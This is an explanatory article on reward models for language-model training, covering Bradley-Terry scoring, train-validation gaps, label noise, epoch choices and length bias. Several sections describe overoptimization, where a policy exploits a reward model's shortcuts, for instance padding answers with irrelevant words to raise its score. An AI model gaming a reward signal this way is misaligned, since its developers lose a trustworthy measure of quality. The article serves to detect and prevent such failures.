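# How to detect overfitting and length bias in reward models

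## What is a reward model, and how can it be right for the wrong reason?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer and people cannot read every response that a language model produces during training. They collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one training stage among several (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often reward correctness directly, and they use reward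 models for the qualities that no program can check.

### From human choices to a number

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Other projects show two responses and ask for a rating on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though training usually uses only which response was preferred, not by how much. Some replace the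 human judge with another language model, or pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

"Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that response to the other one in the pair. As Lambert points out, both can be wrong. Labelers also disagree with each other. Those who produced the InstructGPT data agreed about 73 percent of the time. The labels therefore contain some noise, so no reward model can reach perfect accuracy on new pairs.

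To build the scorer, engineers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one), and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The engineers replace this layer with a scalar head, a small layer with a single output. The head takes the list at the final token, where the model has processed the whole prompt and response, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Because nothing in this design restricts the score to quality, it can depend on any property of the text that the numbers encode, including length.

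The labels are choices and the output is a number, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Only the difference between the two scores enters. The score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one is the margin. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeler's actual choice:

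loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−margin))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9. The margin is 1.2, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss, and the pairs the model gets most wrong have the most influence on each change. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.77 for the misordered pair and 0.23 for the correctly ordered one.

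Preference accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of pairs with a positive margin. A margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5, and random guessing scores 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one good response with three bad ones for most of its prompts, which lowers the chance level to 25 percent. On ordinary pairs, the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent.

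### How developers use the scores

In RLHF the language model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, the policy π maximizes

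average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_sft)

where y is a response that the policy wrote, π_sft is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without further training the policy. Rejection sampling, a related method, also samples and scores responses, but then trains the policy on the ones the reward model ranked highest.

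These uses differ in how they compare scores, and that matters because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves part of every score undetermined. Take any reward model and add a constant C(x) to all its scores for prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. The new margin is

(r(x, chosen) + C(x)) − (r(x, rejected) + C(x)) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant C(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With C(x) = 10, the scores 2.1 and 0.9 become 12.1 and 10.9, but the margin is still 1.2, the probability 0.77 and the loss 0.26. Since every training pair holds two responses to the same prompt, the constants don't change the total loss, and training does not favor one set of constants over another. Scores of 12.1 for an answer about bread and 3.0 for an answer about tax law therefore don't show which answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point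 about whole domains, that data comparing poems only with poems and code only with code provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

This constant is often harmless. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, so the constant drops out. In RLHF, it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy writes, so the best policy stays the same. Some algorithms also subtract the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes the constant entirely, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes. The constant causes problems when someone pools raw scores, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring responses from an entire data set, or by taking the median of several reward models that each have their own constants. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take such a median, so they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the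 sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

The constant that the pairwise loss leaves undetermined for each prompt can still carry information, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the top 30 percent by reward model score. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the prompt's average score on a separate set of reference responses, which does not change the rankings within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points for all six open reward models in their main comparison. Three of the six had trained on preference pairs, so even their raw scores evidently carried some information for comparing responses across prompts. The pairwise loss does not guarantee this for other models, however, so a test for length bias is more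 reliable when it compares responses to the same prompt.

### A reward model that counts words

A spurious feature is a property that goes along with preferred responses in the data but is not why people preferred them. For example, labelers comparing a cooking assistant's answers might prefer those that give the reason along with the instruction. Reasons add words, so the chosen response might be longer in 70 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that has learned nothing about cooking and only returns the number of words divided by 100 would then have a preference accuracy of 70 percent. The InstructGPT reward models achieved about the same accuracy, so that figure alone would not make anyone suspicious.

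Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response gives the right time and explains it in 40 words. The other restates the question, recounts the history of the egg and gives the wrong time, in 160 words. The reward model scores the first response 0.4 and the second 1.6. The margin for the better answer is therefore −1.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 23 percent that a person would prefer it.

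A reward model can fit preference data well and still be right for the wrong reason. The Bradley-Terry model requires the advantages of response A over B, B over C, and C over A to sum to zero. Differences in length always meet this requirement because length is a single number for each response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the general condition and gives a preference for familiar formats or concise answers as an example that Bradley-Terry scores can represent perfectly. Such a preference reverses the correct order wherever it outweighs the difference in quality. The example also shows that the bias can favor short responses as well as long ones.

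### Overfitting, shared shortcuts and overoptimization

Three different faults can make a reward model's scores misleading, and writers often run them together.

Overfitting is the most familiar way for a reward model to be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the cooking reward model had memorized its training pairs, including that the response with the joke about the grandmother won. It might order 95 percent of those pairs correctly but only 60 percent of the pairs that the engineers had held out from training. The difference between the two accuracies, called the training-validation gap, reveals the overfitting.

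The word counter, by contrast, gets 70 percent on the training pairs and about 70 percent on the held-out ones, because engineers usually split the data at random and longer responses win equally often in both parts. Since the shortcut works equally well on both sets, comparing the scores doesn't reveal it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this problem with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. They observe that nothing in the training data indicated which of the two rules they intended. Testing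 the network on held-out pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule it had learned, either.

Reward models can have nearly equal held-out accuracy and still score responses by different rules. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of that disagreement must come from near-ties, where either choice would do. But near-ties alone don't so easily explain why models from other pretraining runs scored the winning summaries markedly lower than the model that picked them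 did.

Overoptimization concerns what happens once the reward model is finished and a policy trains against it. Lambert draws the line this way: overfitting shows up as a difference between two sets of data on the same task, whereas in overoptimization the policy really does get better at what the reward model measures, and the measure has come apart from the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this visible by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs, of which they used 90 percent to train smaller reward models and held out the rest. They then optimized against the smaller models, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N the gold score followed

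gold score = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and selection beyond that point makes the responses worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and their own scaling law accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

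Selecting the top score out of many favors responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, but this alone may not explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues showed that if the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would improve true quality by less than the scores would suggest, but would never reduce it. True quality did fall, so either the noise has a different distribution or the errors are of a kind that optimization can exploit. A shared shortcut is an error that optimization can exploit. For example, a policy optimized against the word counter can gain a point with every additional hundred words, whether or not they are relevant to the question.

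A reward model can show no gap between training and validation accuracy and still train a policy to give very poor responses, so its developers need more than one test. A large gap suggests the reward model has memorized training pairs. A systematic preference for longer or shorter responses of equal quality suggests it has learned a shortcut. If the same input gets different scores, something besides the prompt and the response is affecting the score.

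## How is the gap between training and validation accuracy measured, and when is it too large?

The training-validation gap means something only if the two accuracies differ in nothing but the pairs they come from. Engineers therefore take one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), leave it unchanged, and use it to score both sets of pairs:

1. Draw a random sample of training pairs, about as large as the validation set, and keep the same sample for every later checkpoint.
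2. Switch off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network at each step. If it stays on for the training pairs only, their accuracy usually comes out too low and the gap too small.
3. Score both samples with the same code, prompt template, length limit and numerical precision.
4. Count the pairs with a positive margin in each sample, count each tie as half a pair, and subtract the two shares.

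The rule for ties follows the definition of accuracy in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Under this rule, a model that gives every response the same score is 50 percent accurate, the same as guessing, while a strict count would give it zero. Ties are not always rare, since the word counter produces one whenever two responses have the same number of words.

### The accuracy in the training log

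Subtracting validation accuracy from the training accuracy that most training software logs doesn't measure the gap during the first epoch. The software processes the data in batches of, say, 64 pairs, and logs the model's accuracy on each batch before updating the weights. The model has not yet learned from the pairs it is scoring, so the logged figure behaves like accuracy on held-out data. Lambert notes that most developers train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. In such a run, the log contains no measurement on pairs the model has already learned from, so the model could memorize thousands of pairs without the log showing it.

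The logged training accuracy has smaller defects too. In a batch of 64 pairs with accuracy near 70 percent, chance alone can move the figure by up to 11 points in either direction. Averaging over many batches removes that noise but includes earlier, weaker versions of the model, so the epoch's average can fall below the final validation accuracy. Rescoring a fixed sample of training pairs after the epoch avoids both problems.

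*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap that looks like overfitting. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and trained reward models for one epoch on 92,858 pairs. Accuracy was lower on the validation pairs than in the training log. The model scored each logged pair before training on it, so memorization can hardly explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the data, since the training pairs compare 47 combinations of summary writers, mostly language models, while the validation pairs compare 241.

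### What has to stay together when splitting the data

When a labeler ranks nine responses to one prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Suppose an engineer shuffles the pairs and holds out a random tenth. One held-out pair might compare the response ranked third with the one ranked seventh. The third-ranked response won five of its seven other comparisons, the seventh-ranked won two of its seven, and most of those comparisons are in the training data. A reward model that has memorized which responses tend to win will order the held-out pair correctly without judging either response. Its validation accuracy rises along with its training accuracy, so the gap stays small however much the model memorizes.

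Scattering the pairs from one prompt across batches also causes overfitting within a single epoch, because the model trains on the same response up to eight times. Lambert says this happened with the InstructGPT data. The usual remedy is to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs does not count 36 times. Otherwise, even the first-epoch log no longer approximates results on held-out data, since later batches contain responses the model has already trained on.

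Each prompt and all its responses should therefore go on the same side of the split. Prompts that differ by only a word or two should also stay together, as should successive turns of one conversation. Splitting by prompt still leaves the same people and language models on both sides, which may not be what the engineer wants to test.

| Held out from training | Usually still shared by both sides | What a lower validation accuracy can reflect |
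|---|---|---|
| Individual pairs | Prompts, responses, annotators, response-writing models | Very little, because the rankings leak across |
| Whole prompts | Annotators, response-writing models | Memorized prompts and responses |
| Annotators | Response-writing models, sometimes prompts | The tastes of particular people |
| Response-writing models | Annotators, sometimes prompts | The style of particular models |

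The InstructGPT reward models were about three points less accurate when predicting the choices of new labelers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the separation of annotators further. Its data come from 87 people who judged answers to their own past chatbot queries, and some of the answers drew on stored memories about them. The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, and tested on the fifth, rotating until each group had been tested. A language model read labeled examples and proposed the scorer's criteria. The researchers reran this step for each split using only the training participants, because criteria based on everyone's labels would have leaked information about the test participants into the model before training began.

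Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the effect of new prompts from that of responses from new models. They started from UltraFeedback, a public data set with four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and removed prompts that occurred twice or had identical responses. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of a human judge. For 51,200 prompts, they trained on two of the four responses and held out the other two for testing. They then built three more test sets: one with prompts absent from training, one with responses from four models outside the pool, and one with both.

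On the three additional sets they measured Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered ones, divided by the number of all pairs. If there are no ties, preference accuracy equals (1 + τ) / 2. Converting the results this way makes the four sets comparable:

| Reward model (standard Bradley-Terry training) | Same prompts, same writers | New prompts, same writers | Same prompts, new writers | New prompts, new writers |
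|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 81% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 84% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 85% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85% | 85% | 80% | 79% |

The reward models' accuracy fell by less than one point on new prompts and by roughly 4 to 6 points on responses from new models. Some of the larger drop may be due to harder comparisons rather than unfamiliarity. The original responses came from models ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, whereas the four new models all have at most 7 billion parameters, so their responses may be closer in quality and harder for any judge to rank. Even the first column shows accuracy on pairs the reward models had not trained on, and Hong and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training pairs. Their results therefore show how far accuracy carries over to new material, and any gap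 from memorizing the training pairs would be additional. Still, a validation set split only by prompt would have missed nearly all of the loss they found, which matters because a policy in training keeps producing responses that no model in the training data wrote.

### How many pairs the measurement needs

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a 95 percent confidence interval of about

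p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a reward model orders 85 percent of the sampled training pairs correctly and 70 percent of 2,000 validation pairs. The confidence interval around the 70 percent is about 2 points either way. If the training sample also has 2,000 pairs, the interval around the 15-point gap is about 2.5 points either way, so the gap is clearly real. With only 200 validation pairs, the interval around the 70 percent widens to about 6 points either way. The gap could then be anything from 8 to 22 points, and a measured gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Measuring a gap to within 3 points takes about 1,800 pairs in each sample.

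Lambert suggests evaluating on 50 to 200 held-out pairs while tuning a small reward model. That is enough to detect a failed run, but with 50 pairs the confidence interval for accuracy extends almost 13 points either way.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranking are not. If 2,000 validation pairs come from rankings of nine responses, they cover only about 56 prompts. If the results of pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of just 0.1, the interval grows from 2 points to more than 4. It is safer to draw prompts at random with replacement many times, recompute the accuracy for each draw, and measure how much it varies.

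Published accuracies do not always come with enough detail for a comparison. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports an accuracy of 64.8 percent, plus or minus 1.6 points, for a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers were trying to match an earlier model of that size, whose reported accuracies ranged from 57.4 to 67.5 percent, but they could not tell which part of the data those figures came from. They also evaluated the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. This common choice tends to make the gap look too small, because the best of many noisy measurements is on average too high. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on a third set of pairs that was not used to choose it removes this error.

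### The ceiling that wrong labels set

Some labels are mistakes, and a good reward model should disagree with them. Suppose a random 25 percent of the labels are wrong, meaning that careful judges would have chosen the other response. A perfect reward model would then agree with 75 percent of the labels on both the training and validation pairs. If a model scores 90 percent on the training pairs, correctly labeled pairs can account for at most 75 of those 90 points, so the model has fitted wrong labels on at least 15 percent of the training pairs. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the model must have memorized pairs to fit them.

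Noise also lowers validation accuracy in a way that is easy to mistake for a bad model. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the model agrees with careful judges on a share a of the pairs, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.25, this comes to 0.70, so a model that scores 70 percent on the validation pairs may judge 90 percent of them correctly.

Nobody observes e directly, but the rate at which labelers agree with each other gives an estimate. Two labelers who make independent mistakes at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

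agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

In the data for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. That corresponds to a labeler error rate of about 17 percent and an accuracy ceiling of 83 percent. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate, which is often mistaken for it, because the second labeler makes mistakes too. A reward model can therefore score 80 percent on such data without having memorized any of it.

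The same project's data provide a check on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If they are, and researchers err as often as labelers, the majority vote of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 78 percent of the time. It agreed 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for single labels. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most skilled on the easiest. By the same formula, the ceilings for these two extremes are 77 and 92 percent, so an average over the whole data set is a poor guide to any particular part of it.

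People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). They did so 74 percent of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because there were only 75 cases, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing and kept only the strong ones.

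The estimate of the ceiling fails if labelers' mistakes are not random. When labelers share a bias toward long answers, they agree on the wrong response, and the agreement rate makes the labels look better than they are. A reward model can learn that bias as a general rule without memorizing examples, so no gap appears between training and validation accuracy.

### Why the loss can rise while accuracy stands still

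Engineers often watch the validation loss instead of the accuracy, and the two can move apart. Imagine that a reward model orders 70 percent of the validation pairs correctly and that every margin is 1 or −1. Its average loss is

0.7 · log(1 + exp(−1)) + 0.3 · log(1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.61

Now multiply every score by 5. The ranking is the same and so is the accuracy, but the loss becomes

0.7 · log(1 + exp(−5)) + 0.3 · log(1 + exp(5)) ≈ 1.51

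The loss is more than twice the 0.69 that a model gets by giving all responses equal scores. Pairs the model ranks correctly already have almost no loss left to reduce, while each pair it ranks wrongly now has a loss of about 5. The model has become overconfident, but its ranking is no worse.

Training pushes a reward model toward overconfidence because the loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the margin between the two scores grows. To check whether overconfidence is the whole problem, an engineer can divide all the scores by one constant, chosen to minimize the validation loss. If the loss returns to its earlier level, the order of the responses is intact, and best-of-N picks the same responses as before. Reinforcement learning is still affected, because scores five times as large make the penalty for drifting from the starting model five times weaker relative to the reward,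 unless the developers rescale the scores.

Hong and colleagues followed the growth of the margins inside the network. The overall size of the scalar head's weights stayed near 1 during training, while the lists of numbers that the head receives for chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, much more for some pairs than for others. They consider this uneven growth the main cause of overfitting in reward models (which they call overoptimization), and they add a penalty against it:

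loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

According to the paper, the penalty holds back extreme scores. But the formula restricts only the average, so a batch with one score of 100 and one of −100 incurs no penalty. The measured list sizes did become more uniform, but the reason is less clear than the explanation suggests.

The penalty raised preference accuracy on the four test sets by only a small amount, at most 1.2 points, and the larger Qwen model's loss from new writers shrank only from 5.9 to 5.5 points. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.9 to 55.7 percent but reduced its accuracy on the easy pairs from 87.4 to 81.9 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 70 percent. The effect was more noticeable in policy training, where a policy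 trained against a regularized model wrote responses 39 percent shorter than one trained against the standard model and had a slightly higher win rate when the judge corrected for length. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a related penalty, on the sum of the two scores in each pair, for reward models that handle both images and text, but left it out of its default recipe.

### Gaps that mislead

The gap can be large without any memorization when the validation pairs come from different sources than the training pairs, as they did for Huang and colleagues. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), researchers trained the same kind of scalar head on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested each head on UltraFeedback. The head trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate. How well the training comparisons connected to the test data and the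 size of the margins both helped explain the differences in accuracy, but the data set with the best connection did not produce the most accurate head.

The training and validation labels may also differ in quality. Take a reward model that agrees with careful judges on 90 percent of all pairs and has memorized nothing. If 10 percent of the training labels and 25 percent of the validation labels are wrong, it scores 82 percent on the training pairs and 70 percent on the validation pairs. If the validation labels are the cleaner ones, as can happen when developers have their test data checked more carefully, the 12-point difference reverses and can hide a gap caused by memorization.

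Duplicates between the training and validation data also make the gap look smaller. Suppose a model gets 95 percent on its training pairs and 60 percent on new ones, and 40 percent of the validation pairs also occur in the training data. Its validation accuracy is then 0.4 · 95 + 0.6 · 60 = 74 percent, and the gap appears to be 21 points instead of 35. A shortcut such as length produces no gap if it works equally well on the training and validation data.

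The engineer can resolve much of this uncertainty by holding out some prompts before training, from the same source as the training data and with labels from the same people. If the model scores 85 percent on the training pairs, 83 percent on these held-out pairs and 70 percent on the validation set, then at most 2 of the 15 points between training and validation accuracy can come from memorizing particular prompts and responses, and the other 13 come from differences between the two sources.

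### Is there a threshold?

Neither Lambert's textbook nor the studies by Hong, Huang and their colleagues give a number above which the gap is too large. A single threshold seems unlikely to work, because the meaning of a 15-point gap depends on whether 10 or 25 percent of the labels are wrong and on whether the validation responses come from unfamiliar models.

The gap is also a poor way to choose between reward models. Suppose one checkpoint scores 72 percent on the training pairs and 71 percent on the validation pairs, and a later one scores 85 and 75 percent. The later checkpoint's gap is ten times as large, but it is 4 points more accurate on the validation pairs, a bigger difference than chance would explain with 2,000 pairs.

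A more useful test is whether reducing the gap raises validation accuracy. If the gap is clearly larger than its confidence interval and persists on held-out pairs from the same source, the engineer can train for fewer steps, lower the learning rate or remove repeated prompts, and then measure again. If validation accuracy rises, the gap was too large. If it stays the same, memorizing pairs had not reduced the model's accuracy by an amount this validation set could detect.

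## When do reward models overfit, and what do they memorize?

People usually train reward models for only one epoch because a second epoch made them worse in early projects. Malik and colleagues found that a single epoch isn't always best. Whether repetition hurts depends on the learning rate and probably on the labels. The pairs a model memorizes give some indication of the shortcuts it has learned.

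### The one-epoch rule

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, and its loss on the validation pairs clearly rose. A change of up to 50 percent in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, made little difference.

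Shuffling the pairs from each ranking also caused overfitting within a single epoch, because each response appeared in several pairs. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept each prompt's pairs in one batch, so the model had to score each response only once. This took much less computation and improved both accuracy and loss on the validation pairs.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a more drastic failure, in which reward models memorized so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. Cohere therefore split the training into two stages, starting with a single epoch over about 4 million samples that it considered lower in quality and had relabeled with an ensemble of reward models. At 1,024 samples per batch, that comes to about 3,900 updates, compared with roughly 500 for InstructGPT at 64 prompts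 per batch.

Malik and colleagues obtained a different result when they trained 120 reward models to accompany their benchmark. They varied the starting model, the preference data and the learning rate, and trained for one to three epochs. The two data sets were the Tulu mix, with 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. For eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and data they reported, the reward model with the highest benchmark score had trained for two epochs.

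Their first experiments show more directly what each epoch added. The scores are averages over the benchmark's six domains:

| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
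| Tulu 3, 8 billion | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The second epoch raised the average in four of the five configurations, and the third never improved on the second. Elsewhere in the paper, two pairs of models with the same listed settings differ by about one point, so the gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points could be chance. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points, and the loss of almost 6 points over three epochs at the highest learning rate, are probably too large to be chance.

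### Why the results differ

The learning rate is the only explanation that these experiments test directly. On the Tulu data, two epochs at a rate of 0.000001 gave almost the same score as one epoch at 0.000003. At the lower rate, the model had apparently not finished learning after one epoch, and the second partly made up for the smaller updates. At 0.00002, each additional epoch lowered the score by about 3 points. Ouyang and colleagues found that the learning rate had little effect, but they changed it by at most half, whereas the highest rate in the table is 20 times the lowest. Their rate of 0.000009 falls within the table's range, but the Tulu results may not apply to InstructGPT, because the same learning rate has different effects in different models and with different batch sizes.

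The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rising validation loss, while Malik and colleagues reported accuracy on a benchmark. A model that becomes overconfident can have a higher loss without ranking responses any worse, so both observations could be true of the same model. In an earlier training stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model to imitate answers that people had written. The validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but they trained for 16 because this improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Cohere's collapse is harder to explain this way because its report describes a general failure of performance.

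The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern. If repetition did more harm on smaller data sets, the second epoch should have hurt most on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, and Cohere's model should not have collapsed, assuming it was trained on anything like 4 million samples.

Label noise is a more plausible cause, though this is an inference. The InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate corresponds to an error rate of about 16 percent if their mistakes were independent. A model can fit random mistakes only by memorizing them, and a second epoch gives it another chance to do so. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but a single judge is likely to make the same kinds repeatedly, so a reward model can learn them as a rule. Malik and colleagues trained some deliberately bad models on flipped labels, but the three they list ran for one epoch each, so they don't show whether wrong labels make a second epoch harmful.

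Repeated prompts could also matter. If each response appears in eight shuffled pairs, two epochs can produce 16 updates from that response. Two data sets of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how often they repeat text within an epoch.

A developer who wants to know whether a second epoch helps should compare a complete one-epoch run with a complete two-epoch run, both at the intended learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value by the end of training. In a two-epoch run with such a schedule, the rate is still high after the first epoch, so the checkpoint from that point is probably worse than a finished one-epoch model.

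### How a single comparison can push a score without limit

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overfitting to responses that occur in very few comparisons. The paper replaces the neural network with a table that has one freely adjustable score for each response. In its example, response 1 has a true score of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, but only one between responses 1 and 3.

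If response 1's true score is 1 higher than response 2's, the Bradley-Terry model implies that response 1 should win about 731 of their 1,000 comparisons. The training loss is then lowest when the reward model's scores for the two responses differ by log(731/269), which is almost exactly 1. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 269 comparisons that response 1 lost by more than it would lower the loss on the 731 that it won.

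Response 3 appears in only one comparison, against response 1, so no other comparison limits its score. Although response 3 is worse, it has a 27 percent chance of winning. If it wins, the loss is 0.31 when it scores 1 point higher than response 1, 0.007 when it scores 5 points higher, and 0.00005 when it scores 10 points higher. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training to the minimum would make response 3's score infinite. If response 1 wins instead, the difference also grows without limit, but the order is correct and only the confidence is wrong.

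Zhu and colleagues prove their theorem using the same three true scores. Each of n comparisons, with n greater than 500, pits response 1 against response 2 with probability 1 − 1/n and against response 3 with probability 1/n. Response 3 has at least a 36 percent chance of appearing exactly once, and it then has at least a 26 percent chance of winning, so both happen at least 9 percent of the time. When they do, the expected loss of the fitted scores on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount.

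The result requires that training continues until it minimizes the loss, that nothing limits the size of the scores, and that comparisons with response 3 become rarer as the data set grows. If their frequency stays fixed, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons increases.

The theorem concerns the loss. In its example, accuracy hardly changes, because response 3 appears in only one of every n new comparisons. When n is 1,000, scoring it too high lowers preference accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would miss the error. But best-of-N would select response 3 whenever it was among the candidates, because it has the highest score.

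A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights instead of storing a separate score for each response. Raising one score therefore also affects the scores of similar texts, which provides some of the resistance that the table lacks. But most responses in a preference data set occur in only a few comparisons, and a large network can recognize a long text by its many peculiarities. The theorem shows how memorization can produce extreme margins, but not how many epochs that takes.

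Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why stopping early helps. If all scores start out equal, a single update over the whole data set changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its defeats. Suppose response 3 has won its only comparison. Response 1 has 731 wins and 270 defeats, for a net of 461, while response 2 has a net of −462 and response 3 has a net of 1. The best response still ranks first because one lucky win adds very little to response 3's score. But one epoch of training a real reward model involves hundreds or thousands of updates, so this is only an analogy for the one-epoch rule.

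### Smoothing the labels

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to change the labels during training. Each observed winner starts with a label of 1, meaning that it wins with certainty. After every epoch, they compute

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · probability that the model gives to the observed winner

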